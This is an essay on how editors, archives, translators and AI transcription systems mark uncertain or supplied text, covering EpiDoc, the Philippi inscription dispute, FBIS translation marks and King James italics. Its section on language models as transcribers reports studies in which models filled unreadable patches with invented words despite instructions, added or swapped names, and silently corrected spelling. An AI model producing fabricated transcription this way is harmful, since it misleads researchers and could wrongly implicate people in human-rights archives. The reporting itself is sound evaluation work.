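The first line records a restoration that the editor has low confidence in. The second records a gap of four letters, and the third a doubtful X and a gap of unknown length. Bodard (2025) points out in *Aligning EpiDoc with Krummrey-Panciera 1980* that one such file can produce both an interpreted text and a diplomatic one, which reproduces what is on the stone without the editor's improvements.

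*Editorial restoration* (Tupman 2026) shows the same code for a tentative restoration printed in three styles, all of which mark the doubt with a question mark. One style puts it at the start, as in [?abc], and another puts it at the end, as in Bon[ifatius?]. The third also puts it at the end, but in parentheses, as in [τόκους(?)].

Some print styles lose a distinction that the encoded file keeps. EpiDoc has one code for letters that have disappeared and another for letters that have left unreadable traces. The difference matters because a better photograph might make the traces readable. According to Vanderbilt and Tupman (2026), in *Illegible Characters, Quantity Unknown*, the style named after the epigrapher Silvio Panciera prints unreadable traces of unknown length as [- - -], which is also its sign for lost text, so readers of the printed page can't tell the two apart.

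The file can also list several possible readings of a letter. On one stone from Aphrodisias, the epigrapher Joyce Reynolds found that the last letter before the break could be Γ, Ε, Ζ, Ξ, Π, Σ or Τ. EpiDoc's *Ambiguous Characters with Alternatives Offered* (2025) encodes all seven as unclear readings of one letter, though print has no standard sign for this. A transcriber could similarly list "fifteen" and "fifty" as possible readings of the dose in the clinic voicemail. That would fill the gap in the court rules, which have no notation for a word the transcriber partly heard.

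The wider TEI standard applies its *&lt;unclear&gt;* tag to inaudible words as well as illegible ones, and its sample reasons include "passing truck". EpiDoc restricts the tag to something close to Dow's dot. EpiDoc's community is also strict about gaps. When someone proposed a code for "one lost consonant", Gabriel Bodard advised on EpiDoc's discussion page that encoders should first record one lost letter, then wrap the judgement that it was a consonant around it, however obvious.

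TEI's numerical ratings of confidence are the kind of scale Dow refused. In the example for TEI's *&lt;certainty&gt;* element, an encoder tags "Essex" in "Elizabeth went to Essex" as a person, with a certainty of 0.6. The letters are clear, but the encoder doubts whether Elizabeth visited the earl or the county. A number is easy to store, but Dow's first objection still applies. Another encoder might put 0.7, and there is no obvious way to check either figure unless someone finds out where Elizabeth went.

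### Marks that change or vanish in conversion

Marks can disappear when a text moves from one medium to another. The Aphrodisias editors found that dots under letters did not display properly on every screen, so InsAph shows doubtful letters in green and uses dots only in the version for printing. If a reader copies the green letters into a plain-text file, the colour is lost and the letters look certain. Readers who can't distinguish green from black may miss the doubt even on the website.

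In another case, users have to delete the marks themselves. Patrimonium's *EpiDoc Converter* turns text with Leiden signs into EpiDoc code, so that projects can reuse older editions. Patrimonium tells users to remove every question mark before converting text from EDCS and EDH, two large databases of Latin inscriptions. For text from a third database, EDR, it tells them to replace dotted letters with plain ones, because the converter does not handle dots.

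If the tombstone went through both steps, "[Iul?]iae" would become "[Iul]iae" and the doubtful X would become an ordinary X. The result would be valid code with no sign that the marks of doubt had been removed. EpiDoc has codes for both kinds of doubt, so the loss comes from the converter, not the standard. Users can edit the converted text, and Patrimonium advises them to add the code for certain erasures afterwards, but it gives no such advice about the question marks and dots.

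Scholars also drop these marks when copying by hand. In a 1909 encyclopedia entry, J. Oehler quoted two Athenian inscriptions as calling certain court officials "elected". Dow found that a modern editor had restored the whole Greek word except its last letter. Oehler left out the brackets that marked the restoration, and cited in support a scholar who had rejected it. Dow adds that the officials probably were elected, but that the inscriptions are not evidence for it.

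### What archives ask of volunteers

Archives with millions of handwritten pages can't train every volunteer in the Leiden signs, so they use plain words in brackets. The US National Archives' *Transcription Tips* tells volunteers to keep misspellings and type [illegible] for a word they can't make out, but it has no sign for a word they can partly read.

Instead, the National Archives encourages volunteers to work such words out from context. In a letter of 1789, the long "s" looks like an "f", and volunteers should ask whether "houfe" or "house" makes more sense. In a business letter, they can compare the writer's other letters until they can read a puzzling phrase as "very lowest prices". They then type the answer without a mark. This is the opposite of Dow's rule, but the National Archives has a different aim, which is to help people find documents by searching. A search for "prices"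 works best if the transcript contains "prices". A reader who needs certainty can look at the image of the page.

Other archives have a way to mark a partly legible word. Under the Massachusetts Historical Society's *Full Transcription Guidelines and Tips for Volunteer Transcribers*, volunteers put an uncertain surname in brackets with a question mark, as in [Foster?], and write [illegible] for one they can't read. The question mark applies to the whole name, so a reader can't tell which letters the volunteer was sure of.

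These rules are quick to learn, but they conflict. In Virginia Memory, the Library of Virginia's online collection, [town?] means that the word is probably "town". LA County Library's *Transcription Guidelines* use [Prentiss?] for a guess at the word itself. They also allow [town?] or [name?] when a volunteer has only an idea of what kind of word it might be, so [town?] there could stand for "Pasadena".

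Square brackets vary even more. Virginia's volunteers also use them for corrections, as in "Carlottesville [Charlottesville]". In Programming Librarian's *Transcription Quick Tips*, they enclose words that the writer crossed out, as in "It was [difficult] hard to believe". An epigrapher would take the same brackets to mean that "difficult" is missing. The Newberry Library in Chicago uses double brackets for words that volunteers can't make out, whereas in the Leiden conventions they mark an ancient erasure. Anyone who merges transcripts from several archives, whether for a search engine or to train a language model, would first have to convert the brackets to a single system.

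Encoding avoids the conflict but takes more work. UNFDHI's *Doubts, Comments and Editorial Additions*, a guide for encoding archival documents in TEI, tags the signature "J. Henderson" as unclear, with low certainty, and gives difficult handwriting as the reason. The tag is a permanent part of the transcription, while notes about temporary problems go into hidden comments.

### Language models as transcribers

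Some language models, such as Aeneas, suggest text for the gaps in Latin inscriptions. Others accept images and can now transcribe a page directly, but their accuracy on handwriting varies widely. *Quid est VERITAS?* (2026) cites a 2024 character error rate of 5 to 7 percent on English manuscripts from the 18th and 19th centuries. *CHURRO* (2025) tested systems on handwritten pages in 21 groups of languages and scored how closely each transcript matched the correct one, with 100 for a perfect match. Microsoft's Azure text recogniser combined with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 40.4, scoring 68.4 on Italian, 53.9 on English and 5.8 on Japanese. Newer models have since replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro, so these scores are a poor guide to current accuracy.

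The type of error matters more here than the rate. When one model in the CHURRO tests could not read an 18th-century Dutch letter, it wrote "Dit is een brief" ("This is a letter"), where a volunteer would have typed [illegible]. The model's sentence describes the document correctly, but it does not appear in the letter.

The models can invent text like this even when instructed how to mark a gap. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 set-ups of freely available software on 175 pages from the archives of Uruguay's military dictatorship. Most of the pages are typewritten, some with handwritten notes, and all come from poor microfilm. Where a model accepted instructions, the team instructed it not to invent missing text and to write [ilegible] for anything unreadable. On a patch with no readable text, most of the models whose output the paper shows wrote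 plausible words anyway. The words differed between models, which suggests that they came from what the models had learned about Spanish and not from the page.

The models also added people to lists of names and replaced one person or country with another, even where the page was clear. In an archive that people use to investigate human rights abuses, an extra name could wrongly place someone at a scene. These errors barely affect the usual measure, the percentage of characters wrong per page. The best model had a median of 1.72 percent, against 5.74 percent for the best traditional program. On a page of 2,000 characters, replacing a seven-letter surname with another of the same length adds at most 0.35 percentage points. Gardella and colleagues give examples of these errors but don't count them, so the study can't show how common they are. Privacy rules also kept the leading closed models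 out of the test.

Silent correction of spelling is harder to notice. The model that led the Uruguayan test changed "avejas" to the correct "abejas" (bees) but left the misspelling "permamentes". An epigrapher would have marked each correction with a bracket. A historian could work with a transcript in which every mistake was corrected, or none was. When only some are corrected, a correct spelling is no evidence of what the typist wrote, and a misspelling could be the typist's or the model's.

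Models sometimes seem to make a text look older instead of modernising it. In *Evaluating LLMs for Historical Document OCR*, Levchenko (2025) tested 12 models on 1,029 pages from Russian books printed in the second half of the 18th century. The models inserted medieval letters that printers had already abandoned, and GPT-4o did so in 59 percent of the files. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most accurate model, got 3.36 percent of all characters wrong but 9.83 percent of the characters specific to the period. Because the books were printed, the test measures knowledge of old spelling more than skill with handwriting.

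Using a language model to correct a first transcript can reduce errors or add them. Levchenko reports that the 2024 study of English manuscripts cut its error rate to 1.8 percent this way, but in Levchenko's own Russian test, correction made the results worse. *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources* (2026) also found that every system did worse overall when a model corrected its output. In one case the model changed the correct Latin word "possessores" into the Spanish "poseedores". The results likely differ because models are trained on far more English than old Russian or Latin, which makes their English corrections more reliable.

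A project can also mark doubtful readings by comparing transcriptions instead of asking the model to mark them. In *An HTR-LLM Workflow for High-Accuracy Transcription and Analysis* (2025), an older handwriting-recognition program first transcribed a roll of Latin court records. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then corrected that transcription twice, independently, using the image and instructions not to expand abbreviations. Where both corrected versions differed greatly from the older program's text, the workflow flagged the line as possibly speculative. An editor can check those lines against the manuscript first. The flag is sometimes misleading, since a large change may only mean that the older program transcribed the line badly, and a small change that goes unflagged can still replace the right name with the wrong one.

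## The Alexander and Philippi inscription: restored words used as evidence

Historians who know that square brackets mark restored words have still used those words as evidence. A well-documented case involves a marble inscription from Philippi, a city in northern Greece named after Philip II of Macedon. It records how Philip's son, Alexander the Great, settled a land dispute between the city and Thracians who had moved onto its territory. French archaeologists found it in 1936 in nine fragments, four of which have been missing since the Second World War.

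Parts of the ruling are clear. Alexander has two men, Philotas and Leonnatus, mark out a boundary. He also forbids anyone to sell a certain piece of land, probably woodland, until the city's envoys return. The opening lines, which describe the envoys' mission, are in much worse condition. In English, with the brackets in roughly the right places, the key passage reads:

> ... went as envoys [. . . . . . . . . . . Alex]a[nd]er, and Alexander ...

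### "To the king"

The first editors filled the gap with *pros basilea*, "to the king", so that the envoys went "to King Alexander". The historian N. G. L. Hammond, in *The King and the Land in the Macedonian Kingdom* (1988), called this restoration "almost certain". The title mattered because historians disagree about when Macedonian kings began using it in official texts. Hammond dated the ruling to 335 BC, the year after Alexander came to the throne. If the title appeared in the ruling, it was in official use before he invaded Persia.

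Ernst Badian, a historian at Harvard, attacked this reasoning in a 1989 article, "History from 'Square Brackets'". Hammond replied in 1990, and Badian (1993) answered him in *Alexander and Philippi*. Badian's main objection was that the argument is circular. Editors restored the title because they believed that Macedonian kings used it, and historians then cited the inscription to show that they did. Badian found "not a shred of genuine evidence" for the belief outside the brackets, though he did not claim it was false and wrote that a new inscription might confirm it tomorrow.

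Hammond had argued that the gap has to contain the word "to", followed by a description of Alexander, which makes "to the king" almost certain. Badian compared this to a conjuror's forced card, because the premise already contains the result. The word "to" could just as well stand directly before Alexander's name, which would leave room for something else at the start of the gap. Badian suggested two possibilities:

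| Restoration | Meaning | Greek letters before the name |
|---|---|---|
| *pros basilea* | went as envoys to King Alexander | 11 |
| *-to koinēi pros* | sent a joint embassy to Alexander | 12 |
| *anabantes pros* | went as envoys, travelling up to Alexander | 13 |

The mason did not align the letters in a grid, so the lines vary in length and a difference of one or two letters is not enough to choose between these versions.

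Hammond found the alternatives weak because an embassy always represents its community, which would make "joint" redundant, and because the envoys' journey was irrelevant. Badian replied that rival factions sometimes sent separate embassies (Sparta once had four in Rome at the same time) and that Greek decrees often mention journeys. By Hammond's reasoning, the title would also be redundant, since everyone knew that Alexander was king.

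Hammond also made some better points. He accused Badian of the same fault, writing that the worst restorations are those "affixed to a minimum of surviving letters" and inspired by a historical theory. Badian had suggested that a few letters in the first line might belong to "Persis", the heartland of Persia, which would mean that the envoys had followed Alexander deep into Asia. Hammond also had evidence that did not depend on restored words. A dedication at Priene, on the west coast of Turkey, certainly calls Alexander king. Badian replied that nobody can date the carving securely and that its lettering closely resembles that of a dedication by Alexander's successors. The carving may therefore be too late to support Hammond's argument.

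### Other conclusions from the same gaps

Badian suggested "Persis" cautiously, but the epigrapher M. B. Hatzopoulos restored "from Persis" in the first line and dated the ruling to 330 BC. He concluded that Alexander considered the war over after capturing the Persian city of Persepolis and intended to go home. No other document records such a plan.

Bettermann (2025), in *Der König kehrt zurück?*, re-examined the surviving fragments and scans of old paper impressions of the stone. The horizontal stroke of the letter that editors had read as the *d* of "Persid-" is too high for a delta, and the letter is more likely a sigma. Bettermann argues that without the delta, nothing supports the date of 330 or the plan to return. Hammond was therefore right to distrust "Persis". Bettermann's own date of late 335 is close to Hammond's original date, the winter of 335–334. By 1990, however, Hammond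 had redated the embassy to the spring of 335, and Badian noted that Hammond seemed equally confident of both dates.

Bettermann sides with Badian on the royal title. Every previous editor had supplied it, but he leaves it out because only some comparable inscriptions give it to Alexander. He cites M. M. Kholod, who found in a 2020 survey that the title is securely attested only from the Persian campaign onwards. Paul Iversen, who also published an edition in 2025, keeps the title and uses it to help estimate the average line length at 34 letters. That estimate affects which words can fit in other gaps, so if the title is wrong, some other restorations may be wrong too.

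Even Bettermann's date depends partly on a restoration. He connects the ban on selling woodland with an attempt by Alexander to keep Macedonian timber from the Athenian navy. Only the last two letters of "woodland" (*hylēn*) are clear on the stone, and the first editor read "land" (*gēn*), which has the same ending. "Woodland" is probably right, since the ruling then deals separately with marshes. But a reader judging the timber theory first needs to check the brackets, which mark the restored letters.

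The title of Badian's 1989 article, "History from square brackets", has become a standard warning. A handbook of epigraphy by Bodel, Parca and colleagues lists it among the pitfalls for historians, alongside fakes and problems of dating.

### What may go inside the brackets

Twenty years before this dispute, Dow had compared two opposing doctrines about what editors may print as a restoration. Under both, the restored words must fit the available space and suit the period and place.

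The strict doctrine, which Dow names after the editor J. Kirchner, allows only restorations that are certain in the text. Many qualify, because Athenian decrees repeat the same formulas. The editor takes full responsibility for the bracketed words, and readers can treat them as what was once on the stone. The weakness is that readers give a careless editor's guesses the same trust. Honest editors have to put everything less than certain in the commentary, where it can amount to a second text. Dow observes that students end up pencilling these suggestions into the main text.

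Benjamin Meritt and M. F. McGregor held that editors should also be free to print conjectures. A continuous text is easier to follow than a string of fragments, and it proves that an interpretation could have fitted on the stone, even if the exact words were different. Other scholars can then test and improve the conjecture. Meritt's best example was a damaged passage in Athens's records of tribute from its allies, which scholars restored more and more accurately over several attempts. Dow agreed that the final version was probably right, but credited better knowledge of the spacing and of the names of small cities, which had replaced the earlier guesses.

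Meritt and McGregor thought the brackets protected an intelligent reader well enough. McGregor admitted that epigraphers go wrong when they treat their own tentative restorations as a proven basis for history. He wanted a way to distinguish established from tentative restorations, but hesitated to add another bracket or colour of ink to an already complicated system.

Dow's main objection is that editors use the same brackets for near-certain restorations and for guesses. Specialists can sometimes tell them apart by checking the evidence, but other readers can't, so some of them trust nothing in brackets. Dow mentions a historian who, when using Meritt and McGregor's edition of the tribute records, accepted "only what is on the stone". Such a reader rejects even a restored letter in the middle of a familiar word.

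Writers who quote a restored text also need to keep its brackets. The encyclopedia author J. Oehler quoted the restored word "elected" without them, so his readers had no reason to suspect it. According to Dow, the gap probably held the home district of Athens's chief magistrate for the year instead.

### Formulas and facts

Dow separates restorations of wording, such as a missing formula, from restorations of fact, such as a payment. An editor who restores a payment asserts that somebody paid it. To restore a formula, an editor need only assume that the clerk and the mason followed their usual practice, and if they didn't, the error normally does little harm.

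Meritt and his co-editors restored 18 lines of the tribute list for 443/2 BC, including the cities' names and the amounts they paid, although no letter or numeral of those lines survives. They relied on lists from other years, which have mostly the same cities in mostly the same order. Dow thought it quite probable that these cities had paid, but a drought, a storm or a local revolt could have reduced any of the amounts. The editors had found many irregular payments in other lists and wrote that this had shaken their confidence in some of the restored figures, but they put the doubtful figures in the same brackets as the rest.

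"To the king" doesn't fit neatly into either group. For someone studying the land dispute, it is a harmless formula, since everyone agrees which Alexander received the envoys. But it becomes a restoration of fact when a historian cites it to show which formula people used in 335 BC. So the risk in a restoration depends partly on the reader's question, which an editor can't always foresee.

Restored formulas can also be wrong, as Dow found with his own work. He once restored 14 whole lines of an Athenian inscription to estimate the height of the slab. The back of the slab was a *kleroterion*, a device for choosing people by lot, and he needed the height to work out how many slots it had. A reviewer, M. Feyel, objected to so much invented text. Dow thought Feyel had missed its purpose, but blamed himself for not labelling it plainly as conjecture. In 1962 he joined the surviving fragments and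 confirmed that his version was two lines too long, because the Athenians had left out some of the usual phrases. The estimate of the slots hardly changed, since it needed only the approximate length, but a historian who quoted the 14 lines as an Athenian decree would have included some words that were not in the original.

### Dow's question mark

Dow's compromise makes the small question mark one of four choices open to an editor:

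- Print the restoration in brackets with no question mark if it is beyond reasonable doubt, for example because the same formula often appears in the same place in similar documents.
- Add a question mark if the restoration is probable but lacks enough independent support.
- Put a heading such as "Conjectural restoration" above a text that would otherwise be full of question marks.
- Move rough suggestions to the commentary, including any that don't fit the space.

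Most restorations of lost poetry also belong in the commentary, since a modern scholar is unlikely to guess a good poet's exact words. Dow would ban from the text any wording the editor knows to be wrong, even if it conveys the likely sense.

The rules give editors more work, because they have to classify each restoration and can be criticised for getting it wrong. Dow hoped that this would also push them to explain their reasons. He acknowledged that editors would be tempted to give themselves the benefit of the doubt, and thought that only pressure from colleagues could stop them. Hammond might well have printed "to the king" without a question mark, since he considered it almost certain. He would have found it harder to meet the requirement for parallels, since Badian knew of no document from any city that gave the title to one of Alexander's predecessors.

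No published experiment appears to have tested whether readers trust a restoration less when it has a question mark.

### Ranked restorations from Aeneas

A printed edition usually gives one restoration for each gap. Aeneas, an AI model for Latin inscriptions, can list several, ranked by its estimate of how probable each is given the surviving text around the gap. For the invented tombstone with three letters missing before "iae", it might rank "Iuliae" first and "Aeliae" second. An editor can see from this list that another restoration is possible, but not from "[Iul]iae" alone.

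Google DeepMind's *Aeneas transforms how historians connect the past* (2025) reports that the model's top 20 candidates included the correct restoration for 73 percent of gaps of up to ten characters when the gap's length was known, and 58 percent when it was not. An editor who records how many letters are lost therefore gives the model useful information. Both figures count a correct answer in twentieth place as a success, so they don't show how often the first suggestion is right.

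Aeneas also searches for parallels, meaning inscriptions with similar wording or context. It converts each text into numbers that represent its wording, date and origin, then looks for close matches among more than 176,000 Latin inscriptions. Google DeepMind asked 23 historians who regularly work with inscriptions to restore, date and locate texts from a set of 60. They worked first alone, then with either the model's parallels or both its parallels and its predictions. They did best with both. Some of the improvement could have come from looking at the same text a second time.

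The historians also became more confident, which helps only if their confidence rose mainly where their answers were right. Google DeepMind's announcement does not compare their confidence in right and wrong answers, so we can't tell whether a plausible list made them too sure of some bad restorations.

The model can also show alternative dates. For the *Res Gestae*, the emperor Augustus's account of his own achievements, it gave a smaller peak of probability around 10–1 BC and a larger one at AD 10–20. These match the two main views among historians, a disagreement that a single best date would have hidden.

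*Restoring and attributing ancient texts using deep neural networks* (Assael, Sommerschield and colleagues, 2022) introduced Ithaca, a similar model for Greek that now runs on Aeneas. Given the broken line from Philippi, it might well rank "to the king" first, because the title is common in later inscriptions. That would not answer Badian's question of whether the title was already in use in 335 BC. The ranking could even be circular in the same way as the original argument, if the training texts included editors' restorations without the brackets. The parallels would be more useful, because a historian could search them for an inscription from before the Persian campaign in which the word "king" is still legible on the stone.

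## Supplied and unclear words in translations

Most readers of a translation can't check it against the original because they don't know the language, whereas a historian who doubts a restored word in an inscription can look at the stone, or at least a photograph of it. Translators also supply words all the time, because some words that can be left out in one language are required in another, such as "is", which is often omitted in Greek but not in English. A translator therefore has to decide which supplied words readers need to know about before marking them.

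### A key on the back page

The US Foreign Broadcast Information Service (FBIS) translated foreign news, mainly for intelligence analysts and policymakers. It grew out of a unit that President Roosevelt set up in February 1941 to monitor foreign shortwave radio, as Leetaru (2010) recounts in *The Scope of FBIS and BBC Open-Source Media Coverage, 1979–2008*. From 1974 the public could buy its reports too. By 1992 its staff watched 790 hours of television each week and read over 3,500 publications, in 55 languages.

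The Foreign Broadcast Information Service (FBIS) printed a key to its marks on the last page of *Proliferation Issues* (1993), a collection of 24 news items about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

| Mark | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Square brackets | FBIS supplied these words | "[Ukrainian] President Kravchuk" |
| [Text], [Excerpts] | How FBIS processed the item | "[Text] Warsaw, May 4" |
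| Parentheses around a name | FBIS spelled an unfamiliar name by its sound | Colonel (Belenko) (invented) |
| Parentheses with a question mark | The word was unclear, and FBIS supplied one that suits the context | (?fifty) milligrams (invented) |
| Other parentheses | The source's own remark | "(data provided by USIA)" |

FBIS used square brackets for several kinds of addition. It put "[3 May]" after "Monday" so that people reading weeks later would know which Monday was meant. In a report from South Korean television, it put the Korean term "[imsi sachal]" after "ad hoc inspection", which let readers who knew Korean judge the translation. It also used brackets to identify speakers, and a missing name could mislead. In an interview in *Soviet Union International Affairs* (1990), an earlier FBIS publication, a reporter from the newspaper Izvestiya asks where the money for UN peacekeeping comes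 from and then appears to answer the question. The answer almost certainly belongs to the UN official Veruz Sadri, but no bracketed name separates it from the question.

FBIS put "[Excerpts]" at the top of an item when it had left something out, and "[passage omitted]" where it had made a cut. Leetaru explains that FBIS excerpted a long broadcast or article when only part of it was relevant, which happened in about 5.6 percent of reports a year between 1993 and 2004. Readers could see where a cut was but not how long it was. A bare "(indiscernible)" in a court transcript doesn't show the length of a gap either, though that gap is unintentional.

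"[As received]" appears twice in the 1993 issue. In one case, a South African news agency had written "the Vaal puts [as received] waste repository", splitting the name of a site called Vaalputs. In the other, a Japanese agency quoted "a senior U.S. official" and then wrote "They said [as received]", although it had mentioned only one person. Both agencies wrote in English, so readers could also tell from the mark that the oddity was not a translator's mistake. The mark is slightly weaker than a court transcriber's "[sic]", which means that the speaker really said the word, because it means only that the text reached FBIS in that form. The fault could lie with the speaker, the agency or the transmission.

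FBIS did not mark every such slip, so a reader couldn't assume that an unmarked date was right. For example, it dated an Armenian agency's report 4 May but left the report's opening, "Yerevan, 4 Apr", without comment.

### A guess and a warning in one mark

If FBIS had transcribed the clinic voicemail, the dose might have read "(?fifty) milligrams". The nurse would see the transcriber's best guess and know it was a guess. Few professional conventions allow a guess to be marked this way. The rules for court transcribers and medical transcriptionists include no such mark, and the closest equivalent is the form "[Foster?]", which some archives ask their volunteers to use.

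FBIS's mark, however, doesn't show how much of a word the listener heard. According to the key, the marked words "were not clear from the original source" and FBIS supplied them "as appropriate to the context". That covers both a word the listener mostly heard and one inferred almost entirely from the surrounding sentence. An epigrapher would put a dot under a letter in the first case and brackets around it in the second. If the voicemail transcript had "(?twice) a day", the nurse could not tell whether the transcriber had caught part of the word or heard only the truck. The mark also gives only one candidate, so "(?fifty)" doesn't show that the alternative was "fifteen".

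Fraser's experiments showed that a suggested wording changes what people hear when they replay a recording. This effect would have mattered less to readers of FBIS reports, since few had the recording or knew the language. For them, a hedged guess was usually more useful than a gap. No published study appears to have tested whether analysts noticed the question mark or gave the word less weight because of it. The 1993 issue contains no words marked this way, perhaps because 18 of its 24 items came from the press and news agencies.

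The marks are also hard to interpret without the key, which is not included when an item is copied. The Castro Internet Archive credits FBIS for its text of Castro's *When the people rule* (1959), a speech to a huge crowd in Havana who could not hear the loudspeakers. One sentence reads "It is very difficult to speak when [one cannot be heard] perfectly well". The bracketed words could come from FBIS or from the archive, and a visitor to the site can't tell which. Conventions change over time as well. In the CIA's files, a translation of a later speech, *Castro Assails Attack on Havana Shore Area* (Castro, 1965), begins with "(Text)". Under the 1993 key, the parentheses would mark that word as a remark by Castro.

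### Italics in the King James Version

The translators of the King James Version, the English Bible of 1611, marked the words they supplied with a change of typeface. Sebastian Münster had already used smaller type for added words in a Latin translation of 1534–35, and William Whittingham had used italics for them in an English New Testament of 1557. Whittingham explained in the preface that readers could easily tell these letters "from the common text" (Jackson, Judd and Seely, 2006, *Chapters, Verses, Punctuation, Spelling, and Italics in the King James Version*).

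In 1611 the printers set the Bible in black letter, a heavy Gothic type, and put the supplied words in small roman letters, which look lighter. Later printers set the main text in roman and the supplied words in italics. Italics are now commonly used for emphasis, so the supplied words, which were once less prominent than the rest of the text, now stand out.

Specht writes in *The Use of Italics in English Versions of the New Testament* that laypeople and even theological students sometimes take the italicised words for the most important ones. His example is a prophet's order to his sons in the First Book of Kings: "Saddle me the ass. And they saddled *him*." Stressing "him" makes it sound as if the sons saddled the prophet. Specht adds that most copies of the Bible have no preface to explain the italics. In 1978 the magazine *Ensign* printed a question about whether the italics were for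 emphasis. Matthews (1978) replied in *Why are some words italicized in the Bible?* that they were, "but not for emphasis in the usual sense", and that they identified words the translators had added. This is fair evidence that the misreading happens, but Specht was reporting an impression, and nobody appears to have surveyed readers to measure how common it is.

Readers who do know the rule face another difficulty, because the italics cover additions of very different importance:

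- Most supply a word that English grammar needs, such as "is" or "was".
- Some interpret the text. In "The *church that is* at Babylon" (1 Peter 5:13), the Greek has only a feminine "she who is in Babylon", which could conceivably mean Peter's wife.
- A few mark doubt about the source. The translators italicised half of 1 John 2:23, evidently because they were unsure that the words belonged in the Bible at all.

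The third use is rare. In an essay on the website Biblia, the nineteenth-century editor F. H. A. Scrivener could find only one clear case from the translators themselves, the verse in 1 John. Later editors added another when they italicised "as though he heard them not" in the story of the woman taken in adultery. Specht reports that scholars now regard the words in 1 John as genuine and those in the story as a later addition. Readers cannot tell from the italics that the two cases differ, or that either involves more than English grammar.

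Editors also applied the rule unevenly. In Luke 1:27, "whose name was Joseph" and "the virgin's name was Mary" both lack a verb in the Greek, but only one "was" is in italics. Chapter 11 of John had no marked words in 1611, 15 in a 1638 edition and 19 in a 1979 edition. Jackson and colleagues attribute the increase to editors who kept extending the practice. A reader comparing editions could easily think that the translators had become less sure of the text.

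The committee behind the Revised Standard Version (1946–1952) dropped the italics for supplied words because it considered these words "an essential part of the translation". Specht agrees. He argues that marking them assumes each Greek word has an English equivalent and that anything left over is an addition. But a translator who renders a Greek phrase with a natural English one hasn't added to its meaning. He also points out that nobody has devised a mark for Greek words that the translator leaves out. Dewey Beegle, whom Specht cites, judged 75 to 90 percent of the King James italics worthless. David Norton removed them from the main text of a 2005 Cambridge edition. Grace Life Bible Church's *Lesson 258 Assessing the Printed History of the King James Text* (2025) quotes Norton's view that they offer only a "very slight suggestion" of how the translators understood the relationship between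 the languages.

If translators remove all the italics, readers also lose the warning about "church". Specht suggests adding a footnote with the literal meaning wherever the translation departs radically from the original, which spares readers thousands of marks on words like "is". Dow similarly advises epigraphers to put weaker conjectures in a commentary.

### "Meaning of Heb. uncertain"

A translator can read every letter of a word and still not know what it means. This doubt is about the word's meaning, not about whether the text was copied accurately or whether the statement is true. Brettler (2022), in *A Nitpicking Lover in Song of Songs 1:7*, writes that the most common footnote in the Jewish Publication Society's translation of the Hebrew Bible is "Meaning of Heb. uncertain".

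In the verse Brettler discusses, a woman asks her lover where he pastures his sheep, so that she need not be "as one who strays" beside the other shepherds' flocks. A small raised "a" at each end of the phrase shows which words are in doubt. The verb usually means "to wrap", but it is hard to see why she would be wrapped. Several ancient translators wrote "wandering", as if two letters had changed places. A rarer verb with the same spelling means "to pick clean", and the New English Bible of 1970 has her picking lice. Brettler finds that reading quite possible but remains undecided, and thinks the footnote was wise. However, the footnote doesn't list the alternatives, so a reader might think the doubt is over a slight variation on "strays" and not a choice between wandering and picking lice.

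Readers can take the note as a sign that the translators are incompetent. Someone once asked Harry Orlinsky, the editor-in-chief of the society's translation of the Torah, "Couldn't you find anyone who knew Hebrew better?" Readers can also doubt more of the text than the note covers. In Douglas Jacoby's *Q&A 0296 Footnotes*, a reader asks how anyone can clearly understand a passage if the translators don't know what one of its words means. Jacoby replies that 99 percent of the sentences in the Old Testament are fairly certain, but he doesn't explain how he arrived at the figure.

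Translators have long worried about such reactions. The Biblical Archaeology Society's *Endnote 20* observes that the 1611 preface to the King James Version discusses whether the translators should have concealed the uncertainties from readers. One way to conceal them is to change the Hebrew to something that makes sense and translate that. Without a note, the resulting English reads as smoothly as an undisputed verse. JHOM, a Jewish heritage website, describes altering the text this way as a common scholarly response to difficult passages in the prophets.

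### Certified translations and translators' notes

Courts and government offices often require a translator to vouch for a translation. A US immigration rule, 8 CFR 103.2(b)(3), requires a full English translation of any foreign-language document. The translator must certify that it is complete and accurate, and that they are competent to translate from that language. The rule doesn't prescribe a mark for illegible text, but by custom translators type "[illegible]" for a word they can't read and describe what they can't translate, as in "[round stamp]" or "[signature]".

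Suppose a birth certificate has a smudge over the day of the month. "[illegible] March 1987" is a complete and accurate translation of what the page shows. If the translator takes "14" from the person's passport and types it without comment, the date may well be right, but the translation is no longer accurate, because nobody can read "14" on the certificate. The translator can instead write "[Translator's note: day illegible; passport gives 14]". Like the Alaskan transcriber's "see clerk's log notes", this gives the source of the added fact. It is longer than a question mark, but it lets an official check the passport. As with a court transcript, the certification covers only whether the translation matches the original, so an accurate translation of a forged birth certificate can still be certified.

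### Predicting which words are wrong

Machine translation programs produce fluent text without any of these marks. Professional translators called post-editors often correct it. Word-level quality estimation predicts which words are wrong without a correct translation to compare them with, and an editing program can then highlight those words for post-editors.

Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, tested whether such highlights help. They recruited 42 professional translators, half working from English into Italian and half into Dutch. Twenty-four of them did the main editing, and the others helped to create the highlights or judge the results. The texts were 64 short documents, a mixture of social media posts and abstracts of medical papers. Everyone in a language group corrected the same machine translation, but different translators saw different highlights:

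- **None.** The translators saw plain text.
- **Human.** Three other translators had already corrected the text. A word that two of them had changed got a highlight for a minor error, and a word that all three had changed got one for a major error.
- **Trained.** A program called XCOMET, which had learned from errors that people had marked, chose the words.
- **Uncertainty.** The researchers ran the translation model ten times with random parts of its network switched off, and highlighted words whose probability varied a lot between runs.

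Each condition had only three translators per language. To keep the groups comparable, the researchers first timed everyone and gave each group a fast, an average and a slow editor.

No type of highlight consistently made people faster, and speed depended more on the individual than on the type. On the medical texts, two thirds of those who had highlights were slower with them, some taking up to twice as long as when they later worked without. On social media posts, two thirds were faster, by up to three times. Sarti and colleagues suggest that translators stop to check terminology when a medical term is highlighted, but can fix a clumsy phrase in a post in seconds.

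### Did translators follow the highlights?

Translators may change a highlighted word because it is wrong or just because it is highlighted. To separate the two, Sarti and colleagues checked whether translators who saw no highlights made their edits where the highlights would have been. The table shows how many times more likely translators were to change text inside a highlight than outside one.

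| Highlights | Italian, seen | Italian, not seen | Dutch, seen | Dutch, not seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.62 | 6.00 | 4.33 | 2.55 |
| Trained | 2.00 | 3.50 | 3.43 | 2.33 |
| Uncertainty | 2.27 | 2.75 | 2.50 | 1.83 |
| Random words | – | 1.20 | – | 1.14 |

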